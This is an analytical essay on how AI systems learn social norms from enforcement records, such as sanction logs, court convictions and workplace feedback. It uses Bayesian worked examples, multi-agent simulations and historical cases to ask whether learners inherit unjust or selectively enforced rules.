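# Whether norms learned from enforcement inherit the injustice of what gets enforced

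## How a machine reads norms from punishment, and what the record leaves out

Norm learning is the branch of AI research in which a machine works out a community's rules without a rulebook, by watching the community, including what it punishes. Suppose a company puts a security robot in a shopping centre and gives it no list of rules, only the human guards' log of a year of interventions and the camera footage from that year. The log has entries like "two boys skateboarding by the escalators, sent out" and "man on the benches since noon, moved on". The footage lets the robot count the skateboarders and bench-sitters the guards left alone. With enough entries, the robot can predict fairly well what will make a guard intervene, and the company wants it to patrol based on those predictions.

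A *sanction* is a cost or an expression of disapproval, such as a fine or a telling-off, that someone imposes on a person for something they did. The *enforcer* is whoever decides whether to sanction (here, the guards), and the *learner* is the AI system that infers norms. The learner's data are the *enforcement record*, which consists of acts, the people who did them, and whether a sanction followed. An *enforced norm* is a rule whose violation a community actually sanctions. A *justified norm* is a rule that people have good moral reason to follow, whether or not anyone enforces it.

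Many rules are both enforced and justified. The guards stop shoplifters, and people have good reason not to steal. The guards also enforce the bench rule, but it is debatable whether a shopping centre should move on people who only want to sit down. Some justified norms, such as holding a door for a stranger with a pram, are missing from the log because no guard has ever enforced them.

David Hume complained that moral writers would describe how things are and then, without explaining the step, start saying how things ought to be. In its usual modern form, his point is that purely descriptive premises never yield a moral conclusion by logic alone. To get from the description "The guards moved on forty people who sat on the benches" to the moral conclusion "People ought not to sit on the benches", the robot needs a further premise, such as "one ought not to do what the guards punish". No entry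 in the log supplies that premise, so somebody has to add it. It's worth looking for where somebody did so in each of the learners below.

The gap matters less for some rules, because they are worth following largely because everyone else follows and enforces them. If the guards make people stand on the right of the escalator, then the right is the side to stand on, and a learner that finds this custom in the log has nearly everything it needs. The custom still depends on the moral premise that people shouldn't get in each other's way for no reason, but hardly anyone would dispute that, whereas people do dispute the premise behind the bench rule.

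### How one sanction changes the odds

One way to turn the log into norms is to treat "this norm is in force here" as a hypothesis and compute how probable the entries make it. The tool is Bayes' rule:

P(norm | sanction) = P(norm) × P(sanction | norm) / P(sanction)

P(norm) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before it processes the entry. P(sanction | norm) is the *likelihood*, the chance of this sanction if the norm is in force. P(sanction) is the overall chance of the sanction, whether or not the norm is in force. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the entry, which becomes the prior for the next entry.

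Take the hypothesis that the centre has a norm against long stays on the benches, and give it a prior of 20 per cent. Suppose the guards notice half of all long stays and, if there is a norm, act on 80 per cent of those they notice. Suppose also that in 5 per cent of cases a guard tells someone off for reasons that have nothing to do with any norm, such as a bad mood. If the norm is in force, the chance that a given bench-sitter meets with a sanction is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.43. If there is no norm, only the stray 0.05 remains. The robot now reads one entry in which a guard moved a bench-sitter on:

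posterior = (0.20 × 0.43) / (0.20 × 0.43 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.086 / 0.126 ≈ 0.68

So one entry raises the probability from 20 to 68 per cent, and a second would raise it to about 95. A bench-sitter whom the guards left alone is weaker evidence in the other direction, because guards who miss half of everything would often have done nothing even if sitting there were forbidden. One such case lowers the probability from 20 per cent to 13.

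This calculation has no term for whether the rule is good. With the same numbers, the posterior would be 68 per cent for a rule that everybody would defend or for one that nobody would. That is not a defect in Bayes' rule, which is used here only to estimate whether the norm is in force. But people can mistake a 95 per cent probability that a norm is in force for a 95 per cent endorsement of it.

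The formula for the chance of a sanction comes from a working system. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a learner that watches other agents move around a graph and compares each candidate norm ("never enter node n", "after node c, go next to node n") with the hypothesis that there are no norms. It uses three fixed probabilities: that someone notices a violation, that whoever notices it sanctions it, and that a punishment occurs for some private reason, such as malice. The first two are 0.99 and the third is 0.01, so these enforcers are far more reliable than the guards in the example. Each candidate norm starts at odds of one to two. With those values, the formula gives a norm odds of about 49 to 1 in favour after a single punished step, and about 100 to 1 against after a single unpunished violation. How much a learner should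 infer from a guard's failure to punish depends almost entirely on how attentive it assumes the guards to be.

The model applies the same three probabilities to the whole population, with no separate rates for different enforcers or kinds of offender. Its learner can distinguish sanctions for breaking a norm from those driven by a private grudge only by how often each occurs. Cranefield and colleagues mention weighting sanctions by how much the learner trusts the agent who imposes them as future work.

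In their experiments, on random graphs of 35 nodes, the learner complied with the true norms about 60 per cent of the time across a wide range of violation rates. When agents broke the norms in 30 per cent of cases, sanction signals helped the learner avoid forbidden plans but also led it to rule out some permitted ones, possibly because stray punishments had made permitted actions look forbidden. The paper's conclusion reports the opposite effect on permitted plans, so that detail is best left open. Five years later, *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) removed the need to list the candidate norms in advance. Its learner searches a grammar of possible norms by random sampling, and was tested on a simulated robot arm.

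Cranefield and colleagues had their learner treat obedience as evidence, as well as punishment. If an agent takes a long route when a shorter one was open, a norm may forbid the shorter one. People seem to reason similarly. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) models everyday judgements that a norm exists as inference over a network in which both norms and personal desires can cause an action, so an observer has to work out which of them caused a given action. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conceptual paper on what a robot would need to handle human norms, illustrates the difficulty with a hot day at the beach. Many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queue is there because of a norm.

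The same paper defines a norm as an instruction to act, or not to act, in a certain way in a given context, where enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. The definition doesn't mention sanctions. They often result from that demand, but a community could keep a norm without ever punishing anyone. A prohibition that everybody respects therefore leaves no entries in a log of sanctions. Praise for ordinary good behaviour, such as standing in a queue, is also rare, so norms that require something are harder to learn than norms that forbid something. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* concludes that expressions of disapproval are scarcest in the well-behaved communities where one would most like to train a robot.

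### The Classifier Norm Model

The Bayesian model doesn't specify what the learner does with the probability it computes. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential design, the Classifier Norm Model, in which agents learn what their group punishes and then join in the punishing. A journal version followed in 2023. The agents act in a simulated world where they can "zap" one another with a beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 time steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts ten points of reward from the target and removes it from the game for a while.

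Every agent can see a public record of sanctions. Whenever agent *i* has agent *j* in range and is able to fire, the record logs a sanctioning opportunity, including who had it, towards whom, in what context, and whether a zap followed. Firing counts as disapproval, and doing anything else counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues explain the rule with car horns: every moment in which a driver could honk at you and doesn't is an approval event. Under the same rule, a guard in the shopping centre who walks past a bench-sitter without saying anything has approved of the sitting, even if he was looking at his phone. The Bayesian learner had a number for guards who fail to notice, but this record doesn't distinguish them from guards who approve.

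Each agent then trains a private classifier, a small neural network that estimates from the scene the probability that the group would punish. Training is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network predicts zap or no zap, compares the prediction with the record, and adjusts. Agents change colour according to what they last did, so the classifier usually needs only a single frame. The paper compares this to a child with chocolate all over its face, whom you can scold without having seen the theft.

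According to the appendix, the researchers drew 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments for each update and averaged the error over each group separately, which gave the few punishments as much total weight as the many non-punishments. A network that fits such data well will output more than 0.5 for any context that draws punishment more often than average, even if most instances of it go unpunished. If the guards react to one bench-sitter in twenty but only one visitor in two hundred overall, the classifier will mark bench-sitting as disapproved, even though it treats the guards' silence toward the other nineteen as approval.

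The last part of the design gives agents a motive to punish. An agent receives a bonus α when it zaps in a context where its classifier estimates the chance of group disapproval at 0.5 or more, and a penalty β when it zaps in any other context. Not zapping brings neither. In the main experiments, β was twice α. The bonus rewards agents for punishing along with the group, but the design doesn't reward them for following the norm themselves. They learn to comply because they do badly when others zap them.

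Vinitsky and colleagues openly supply the missing premise that acts in their simulation have no moral status of their own, and that what counts as a transgression depends entirely on what the group has sanctioned before. That is a fair stipulation inside the simulation, where there is no fact beyond the group's sanctions for the agents to get wrong, but in a shopping centre there may well be one. They also had real settings in mind, and imagine self-driving cars and human drivers recording honks in a shared database, from which a car could learn the customs of a new city.

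The design worked as intended. In one game, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best by settling on one colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the Classifier Norm Model converged on a dominant colour more often than groups without it, and they earned more reward in total, even after subtracting losses from punishment. In a second game, about cleaning up two kinds of pollution, groups with the model also concentrated on one kind. This is a real benefit for coordination problems like the escalator one, since a group that can't settle on anything is usually worse off.

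But some of the berry groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If early random behaviour happened to include a fair amount of blue planting and of zapping agents who planted nothing, the classifiers learned that pattern, the agents enforced it, and it persisted. Zaps also had a selfish use, since freezing a rival leaves more berries for the shooter, but the record stores selfish zaps as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first "norm" the classifiers learned may have been as crude as zapping whoever might compete for a nearby berry. They grant that in some games the architecture might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and they consider this an advantage for anyone who wants to model real societies. That seems right for social science, but a company choosing software for its robot should treat the same possibility as a warning.

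### Evidence that a norm exists, and a reason to obey it

Later work has moved towards learners that represent norms as explicit rules and need far less experience. The classifiers of 2021 trained for 50 million steps before the researchers froze them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put a newcomer among three experienced agents in a similar world of apple fields and a river that needs cleaning. The newcomer chose among 68 candidate rules, such as "cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty", and within 300 steps it had learned most of the five that the others followed. Part of the speed surely comes from starting with a ready-made list of rules, and planning with such rules takes more computation at run time.

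The newcomer also learned rules other than the five real ones. By the end of an episode, these made up about two-thirds of the rules it held with at least 95 per cent confidence. Some were near-duplicates of real rules. Others were accidents of the environment. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone walk about while the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, and it concluded that doing so was forbidden.

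For the question of inherited injustice, the structure of the agent matters more than its speed. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus an expected cost for breaking norms, and for a single norm the cost of a violation is

(probability that the norm is in force) × (how much the agent minds breaking it)

The learner calculates the probability from its observations using Bayes' rule, and the designer sets the second factor. If the designer sets that factor to zero, a learner that is 99 per cent sure the shopping centre has a bench rule will still give the rule no weight when it acts.

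Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use this split to propose that a sanction gives people both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply. When a guard moves someone off a bench, the people nearby learn that the centre has a rule and that breaking it would be unpleasant. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan haven't tested this proposal, because their experiments contained no sanctions (the newcomer learned only from what others did and avoided). The analysis still looks sound, and it shows how odd the robot's position is. No guard will ever throw the robot out, so the log gives it only evidence, and any motive to act on that evidence has to come from its designers. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say nearly the same thing in passing when they remark that motivation is less of a problem with machines because we can often build in a motive to comply.

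That convenience has a drawback, which appeared in the researchers' last experiment. Three learners with no established norms tried out rules and watched one another. They converged on shared rules, but many of these served no purpose. The researchers think this probably happened because the learners have a built-in dislike of breaking any norm they believe in, even a bad one. That dislike can keep inefficient and even harmful norms in place.

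### Recognising a norm and adopting it

*Norm recognition* means concluding that a norm is in force in a community, and *norm adoption* means using a recognised norm to guide one's own conduct. Travellers often recognise norms without adopting them. A visitor may notice that everyone in a town expects women to sit at the back of the bus, describe the custom correctly, and still sit where she likes.

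Researchers who build systems of many interacting agents have long distinguished recognising a norm from adopting it. Around 2000, Castelfranchi and colleagues proposed "deliberative normative agents", which can recognise a norm, adopt it, or deliberately break it when the context warrants. Alcaraz (2026) surveys this tradition in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, and shows that designs differ widely in how they get from recognition to adoption. One architecture, EMIL-A, forms beliefs about norms and then weighs the expected benefit of complying, taking sanctions into account. Another design removes forbidden actions from the agent's options, so a rule takes effect as soon as the system contains it, and the agent never decides whether to comply. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines representing a norm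 as knowing that people follow it and demand it, and complying as knowing this and acting on the norm for that reason.

Several of the learners described above automatically adopt the norms they recognise. In the Classifier Norm Model, this happens at the 0.5 threshold, above which punishing becomes worthwhile. The newcomer among the apple fields complied with any rule whose probability passed a set level. The agent in the experiments by Cranefield and colleagues obeyed a fixed number of the highest-ranked candidate norms, even where the evidence favoured there being no norm. They call this acting conservatively, and it may well be for an agent that only has to stay out of trouble. It's less obviously conservative for a robot that enforces rules on people, because it could send someone away for breaking a norm that may not exist.

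In simulations like these, it does little harm for an agent to adopt a norm as soon as it recognises it. But the field's research agenda includes little about whether to adopt a norm after recognising it. Alcaraz organises a review of some fifteen years of norm-identification methods around seven questions, among them how to detect prohibitions without seeing any enforcement, how to tell one agent's private habits from the norms of the group, and how to keep up when norms drift. None of the seven concerns whether an agent should follow the norm it has found. That's reasonable in a review of identification methods, but a designer who uses one of these methods gets a list of norms in force and still has to decide which ones the agent should adopt.

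Whether learned norms inherit the injustice of what gets enforced depends on what the learner believes and what it then does. If the record is partial or slanted, the robot can form false beliefs about which rules the centre has and whom they apply to, and better data help with that. But the robot can also have accurate beliefs about an unjust rule, and then better data only make it more certain that the rule is in force. The fault in that case lies in adopting the rule, not in knowing about it. A robot that patrols by the norms a segregated town enforced wrongs the people it stops, while a historian can know exactly what those norms were without wronging anyone.

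Designers have roughly three options at that point. Under *deference*, the robot adopts enforced norms as they stand. Under *filtering*, it adopts only those that pass a test set by higher principles, such as a short list of moral axioms. Under an *evidential reading*, it adopts no norm automatically and treats each sanction as information about both the act and the guard.

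## When the enforced rule is itself unjust

The simplest way for a learner to inherit an injustice is to identify an oppressive rule correctly and then adopt it. The records of the criminal courts of England and Wales document one such rule, against sex between men. They are a useful example because the British state has since disowned many of the convictions.

### A correct reading of a bad law

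Buggery, which mostly meant anal sex, carried the death penalty in England until 1861. In 1885 Parliament added a broader offence, "gross indecency" between men, which covered almost any sexual contact, in private or public, and carried up to two years in prison. A court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of it in 1952, and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. In 1967 Parliament legalised sex in private between two men aged 21 or over, and in 2003 it abolished the offence of gross indecency. Lord Sharkey, who campaigned for pardons, estimated that courts had convicted about 65,000 men under these laws, and that about 15,000 of them were still alive in 2016.

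Suppose a learner reads the court files in 1954. As with the benches in the shopping centre, it starts with a 20 per cent probability that a norm is in force, here one against sex between men. The police hear of very few private acts, so we assume they notice one in a hundred and secure a conviction in 80 per cent of those. A court would hardly ever convict a man of this if there were no norm against it, so we set the stray rate at one in ten thousand. A single conviction then raises the probability from 20 to about 95 per cent, and thousands of convictions make the norm practically certain. The learner is right that the norm was in force. But if a hotel had used this learner to run its front desk and instructed it to uphold the norms it had found, it would have reported two men for asking for a double bed.

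The files did contain a hint that something was wrong. In many cases there was no victim, because both men had consented and both were prosecuted. But a learner could only use that hint if it already assumed that a crime should have a victim, and it couldn't learn that from the convictions. Convictions also rose steeply in the years after 1967, as the police pursued what was still illegal, so a learner that took frequent punishment as a sign of strong condemnation would have missed that public opinion was becoming more tolerant.

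Since 2012, men convicted of consensual gay sex have been able to apply to the Home Office to have the conviction "disregarded", and the law then treats them as if they had never committed the offence. Turing received a royal pardon in 2013. A 2017 Act automatically pardoned men who had died and living men who obtained a disregard, and in 2022 Parliament extended the scheme to a wider range of abolished offences. A pardon alone leaves the conviction standing. George Montague, who was convicted in 1974, said he didn't want one, because accepting it meant accepting that he had been guilty of something. He wanted an apology instead, because a pardon can forgive someone for breaking a good rule and he wanted the state to admit that this rule was bad.

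A learner trained today could learn from the pardons as well as the convictions, and give the convictions less weight. This helps only with injustices that the authorities have already recognised. Recognition took more than a century for gross indecency, and this year's records can't include pardons granted later.

### Why punishment can keep almost any rule going

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, makes the best-known argument that a bad rule can survive even though enforcing it takes effort and brings the community no benefit. If that is right, we can't assume a rule is good because it has survived. In their evolutionary model, people follow strategies, and strategies that do better than others spread.

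In a hypothetical village, everyone burns ten sacks of grain each autumn, though the custom benefits nobody. If a farmer keeps his grain, the others boycott him and he loses the equivalent of fifteen sacks, so he is better off burning it. But each farmer who joins the boycott loses two sacks' worth of trade, so a farmer might prefer to burn his own grain and keep trading with the offender. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain why this is a serious problem for any theory that rests on punishment. Punishers provide a public good, and people who obey the rule but never punish can benefit from the punishment without bearing the losses. If the punishers gradually do worse than everyone else, both the punishing and the burning will stop.

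Boyd and Richerson's solution was a strategy they called moralistic. A moralist follows the rule, punishes people who break it, and also punishes people who fail to punish. In a village of moralists, the farmer who stays out of the boycott saves two sacks and then loses fifteen to a boycott of his own. Write *c* for the cost of following the rule, *k* for the cost of punishing, and *p* for what a person loses when the others punish. The custom is stable when

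*p* > *c* (following the rule beats breaking it)

*p* > *k* (punishing beats looking the other way)

Neither condition includes the rule's effect on the village, because one farmer's choice hardly changes that effect. The same two inequalities can therefore sustain a rule about repairing the flood wall or about burning grain. Punishment is also a very small burden once everybody obeys, because there is hardly anyone left to punish, so a bad rule doesn't necessarily drain the resources of the community that enforces it.

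The result concerns rules that are already common. A lone moralist in a village where nobody burns grain would use up all their resources on boycotts and change nothing, so the model doesn't show how such a custom would start. It also needs people who punish non-punishers, which *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls a questionable assumption about real people. Henrich and Boyd found a way to rely less on that assumption. Each further level of punishment is needed less often than the one below, so the burden on punishers shrinks, and a mild tendency to copy the majority is enough to sustain the punishment.

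Some experimental evidence supports this too. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports an experiment using a slightly modified version of a standard laboratory game in which players pay into a common pot and can then punish one another. Paying in usually makes the group richer. In the modified version it was destructive, but some players still paid in and tended to punish those who didn't. Many others contributed very little, and the experiment leaves open whether such a norm would last. So I would not rely much on "anything else" as a forecast, but it holds up as a warning about inference, because people may keep punishing something that is harmless or even good for everyone.

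Some definitions of norms are neutral about whether a norm is just. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it, whether or not the behaviour has merit. This is a sensible way to describe norms, but it means that a machine could be perfectly competent at normative behaviour while helping to enforce an unjust law, such as the one used to prosecute Alan Turing for homosexual acts.

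### Silly rules

Communities may even benefit from some pointless rules. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule *important* if one person's obeying it directly benefits somebody else, and *silly* if it has no direct material effect on anybody else. They stress that silly rules are not silly to the people who live by them. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers, keep their arrows warm in smoke, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 and used nine. The one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers is mocked for it.

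In the simulation, groups of 100 agents rely on one another to punish rule-breakers, but nobody knows how many of the others will. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim of an outsider, the "scofflaw", and another is a bystander. The scofflaw obeys if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains a point if the bystander punishes and loses a point otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's score doesn't change, but everyone still sees whether the bystander was willing to punish. Members can leave for good at any time and receive zero from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

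When members already knew that 60 per cent were punishers, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them shrank. When members were unsure of the share, silly rules helped. If nine in ten interactions involved a silly rule that was easy to enforce, about three-quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average, while groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. Enforcement of the silly rules had let members learn, with little burden, that they could still rely on the others. If the share of punishers really had dropped, to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was also the right outcome because members no longer benefited from belonging.

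Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit, which is practice. Eight agents forage for berries worth four points each. One kind is poisonous, but agents struggle to connect the illness with the berry because the poison takes 100 time steps to act. It then cuts the value of later berries to one point. In some runs the poisonous berry is taboo. The other agents see an agent that eats it change colour, and they can earn 15 points by zapping the offender, who loses 35. In other runs a harmless berry is also taboo, with the same penalties.

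Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When eating it was taboo, they first became good at punishing and then learned to avoid it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, gave them more offenders to practise punishing early in training, and afterwards they spent less time poisoned, though they also avoided the harmless berry. The group's total reward was clearly higher with the second taboo only in the third and fourth of ten stages of training, so the gain from the silly rule was temporary. The researchers fixed in advance which berries were taboo, and agents that hadn't worked out the poison's effects couldn't tell the two taboos apart.

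Neither simulation includes a harmful rule, so applying their results to harmful rules is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. In both, the benefit of a silly rule comes from punishing people who break it, regardless of its content. A rule that bars one caste from the village well would give the other villagers just as much practice and information about their neighbours. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the scofflaws aren't members of the group and the model doesn't count what happens to them, so a rule that ruined them would appear no more harmful than a dress code.

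The definition of a silly rule has the same gap. It covers how breaking a rule affects other people but not how following it affects the person who complies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of failing to wear a head covering in public, which breaks a silly rule because nobody else is materially affected. Under this definition, a law that forces women to cover their heads would be silly however much they suffered, and so would the law against gross indecency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rightly warn that a machine shouldn't treat every enforced rule as equally important to human values, because it would then cut back on all of them equally when it can't satisfy them all. But a machine that sorted rules only into important and silly would have no category for cruel rules.

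*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn arbitrary rules from enforcement. A small model joins two other agents in discussing exam questions, and the two reply "No response" unless the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as using the made-up word "brimble" for "because". Newcomers that had only a memory of the last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, even when they ran on a leading model. Adding a separate component for inferring norms helped considerably, but the newcomers then also copied the other agents' personal quirks, which nobody enforced, even when copying used up their limited word count.

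At present, such a learner can also mistake someone's habit for a rule, an error that better learners would avoid. Wynn and colleagues chose nonsense rules because a model can't know them from its training data, and they aim for a learner that can pick up whatever norms a community has. Such a learner would pick up the rule about the well as readily as "brimble".

### Enforcing a rule that one privately rejects

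Research on unpopular norms suggests that people may enforce a rule they don't support. Even if two hundred villagers have joined a boycott at some point to enforce a rule about burning grain, the number who approve of burning it could be close to zero. Observers can easily miss this because they naturally take punishment as a sign of approval for the rule.

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) modelled this in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, named after the story in which everyone praises the emperor's non-existent clothes. A few agents in the model are fanatics who truly believe in a norm, and the great majority privately oppose it. An opponent starts to comply when the share of her neighbours who enforce the norm outweighs the strength of her conviction. If the pressure grows enough to outweigh the burden of enforcing as well, she begins to enforce the norm too, which adds to the pressure on her neighbours.

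Whether enforcement of an unpopular norm spreads depends on who can see whom. Suppose there are ten fanatics among a thousand people. If everyone observes everyone, the fanatics are one per cent of the people each person sees, and nobody gives in. If each person sees only eight neighbours, a single fanatic is an eighth of the people a neighbour sees, and two are a quarter. The least committed neighbours give in and start enforcing the norm, and then the next least committed do the same. Centola, Willer and Macy found that a very unpopular norm could spread this way through a population where people see only their neighbours, and that even a few random ties between distant people tended to prevent it.

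The model assumes that people will enforce a norm they object to. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested that assumption. Volunteers rated wines in one experiment and judged an academic text in another. Those who had gone along with the group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. The researchers suggest that people who have conformed worry about looking insincere, and that they attack a dissenter to look like believers. In a further experiment, onlookers did take enforcement as a sign of real conviction. Wine is a low-stakes subject, and I expect the motive to be stronger where insincerity is dangerous, though these experiments can't settle that.

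Private opinion can differ widely from apparent opinion on important matters. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, when Saudi custom usually gave husbands the final say on whether their wives took jobs. About 87 per cent privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63 per cent of the others in the room agreed. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure and offered all of them a service that would match their wives with employers. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent signed up, compared with 23 per cent of those who hadn't. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group.

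The study measured beliefs and behaviour, not punishments. Some of the men may also have told the interviewers what they thought a modern person should say, although that makes the sign-ups harder to explain. Still, the study shows a restriction on women persisting partly because men overestimated how many other men wanted it. An outside observer who judged only by conduct would have overestimated support for the restriction too.

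Whether enforcers believe in a norm doesn't matter to a learner that only has to establish whether the norm is in force, because a norm that everyone secretly hates can be fully in force. It matters a great deal to a designer who wants to treat sanctions as evidence of what people value. If most enforcers punished only to protect themselves, a thousand sanctions may all result from pressure by a few fanatics rather than from a thousand independent judgements. Agents with the Classifier Norm Model also punish without any conviction of their own.

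### Women's roles and the people who police them

The English courts worked from a written statute, but much enforcement has no written rule behind it. The philosopher Kate Manne gives an influential account of one such system in *Down Girl* (2017). She defines misogyny by what women face, whereas people usually think of it as a hatred of women that some men feel. In her usage, *sexism* is the set of beliefs that make a male-dominated order seem natural or fair, and *misogyny*, which she compares to the order's police force, is the hostility that keeps women in their place within it.

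In Manne's account, misogyny enforces rules about giving and taking. Women are supposed to give men attention, sympathy, admiration and care, and not compete with them for power or authority. A woman who withholds what she supposedly owes, or takes what supposedly belongs to a man, faces ridicule, threats or violence. On this account, a man can love his wife and mother and still be an enforcer, because his hostility is for women who step out of the role. Women can be enforcers too. Some women face hostility without having broken any rule, which Manne explains by arguing that attackers often treat one woman as a stand-in for others.

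If she is right, much everyday disapproval enforces unjust rules. Suppose a firm trains an assistant on ten years of staff feedback. None of the feedback states a rule that women should smooth things over, but comments such as "abrasive" and "not a team player" cluster around women who turned down the note-taking or contradicted a senior man. The assistant learns this pattern and advises a woman to soften an email that it would have let a man send. The advice reflects the firm's norms accurately and may spare her some trouble, but it also passes the unjust rule on to her with the authority of a neutral tool.

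Here the enforcers' explanations would mislead a learner further. A court that convicted a man of gross indecency named the offence, but a manager who calls a woman abrasive sincerely believes he is describing her manners. A learner that took such comments at face value would conclude that the firm has a norm of politeness, which nobody would think to challenge.

### Whether enforcement is still some evidence of merit

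Most of the things people punish are bad, such as theft, assault and driving on the wrong side of the road. If four in five enforced rules are useful, a learner that knows nothing about a rule except that people enforce it should think it 80 per cent likely to be useful. This is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's model, which shows only that bad rules can survive, not that they are common.

The evidence gives the reply some support. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* notes that punishment in laboratory games falls mainly on players who let their partners down, rather than on those who do something unusual. Enforcement can also protect knowledge that nobody in the community could put into words. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) mentions that some Latin American groups add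 ash to the pot when cooking maize. People there generally explain this as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill. A learner that dropped every rule without an obvious purpose would drop this one and make people ill.

But a rule's survival counts in its favour only if something weeds out bad rules. *The Evolution of Norms* argues that anyone who claims all norms serve the groups that have them must identify the pressure that selects useful norms, and must also explain codes of revenge and vendetta. The usual candidate is competition between groups. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, punishment within a group can stabilise even practices like female genital cutting, while competition with other groups favours more beneficial norms. This pressure may be slow and patchy. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich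 (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, point out that populations with the same environment and technology often have very different institutions. In an experiment reported by Rebers and Koopmans (2012) in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, competition between groups made people more willing to punish free-riders but did not affect how often they punished cooperators.

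Freedom to leave can also help remove some unjust rules. If people can easily leave a group, it will lose members when a rule makes them worse off than outsiders, so a group that keeps its members probably has rules that suit them. The agents in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model had this option, but most gay men in England in 1954 did not, short of emigrating, and neither does a girl who grows up in a village that practises female genital cutting.

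Even when selection works, it favours rules that are useful to the enforcers or to the group in competition with others, and a rule can be useful to both while oppressing some of the people under it. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* models two populations that want incompatible things, and describes a tendency for norms to form "whatever their content may be". If both populations end up with the same norm, it will suit one of them better. In the model of *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, morality also helps people allocate roles efficiently. A rule that wives do the housework allocates roles and saves every couple an argument, but the wives bear the burden.

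An overall figure such as 80 per cent can mislead because it averages over different kinds of rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town enforces 100 rules, of which 80 are good for the people who have to obey them. Seventy of the rules bind everyone, including the enforcers, and 68 of those are good. The other 30 bind only one group, which has no say in enforcement, and only 12 of those are good. A learner could be 97 per cent confident that a rule about queueing, which binds everyone, is good, but should be only 40 per cent confident about a rule that binds only servants. If it used the town-wide average for both, it would be most overconfident about the rules most likely to be unjust.

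## When a fair rule is enforced unequally

A learner can also pick up an injustice from a rule that almost everyone accepts. For example, if firms sack female financial advisers more readily than male ones for cheating clients, a learner that studies the sackings will absorb that difference along with the rule against cheating. *Selective enforcement* means sanctioning the same act at different rates depending on who does it. It is harder to spot than a bad law because most of the evidence is in acts that went unpunished, which are seldom recorded.

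### One count, three unknowns

Before a guard sanctions someone for loitering, the person has to loiter, the guard has to notice, and the guard has to decide to act. The expected number of sanctions in a group is therefore

sanctions = violations × chance of being noticed × chance of being sanctioned once noticed

Suppose the shopping centre's visitors belong to two groups, A and B, with 1,000 members each, and 100 members of each group loiter. The guards notice 30 per cent of A's loiterers and sanction half of those, which makes 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 sanctions. They watch B more closely and are quicker to act, so they notice 60 per cent of B's loiterers and sanction 80 per cent of those, which makes 48. The centre has wiped its camera footage, so the learner has only the log of these sanctions.

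The same log could have arisen in other ways. If the guards treat everybody alike and sanction 15 per cent of all loitering, then 48 sanctions against B mean that 320 of its members loiter. Or the guards may apply a stricter rule to B, letting members of A stand around for an hour but members of B for only ten minutes. If 320 members of B stay longer than ten minutes and the guards sanction 15 per cent of them, the log again contains 48 sanctions against B.

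A learner that assumes the guards enforce the rule evenly will conclude that B loiters more than three times as much as A, and the robot will follow members of B around, although the two groups behave identically. A learner that assumes B is under a stricter rule will conclude that its members may not linger here, and if it adopts that rule, it will enforce discrimination that was never part of the centre's rules. A learner that assumes the groups behave alike can also go wrong, because if 320 members of B really do loiter, it will conclude that fair guards are biased.

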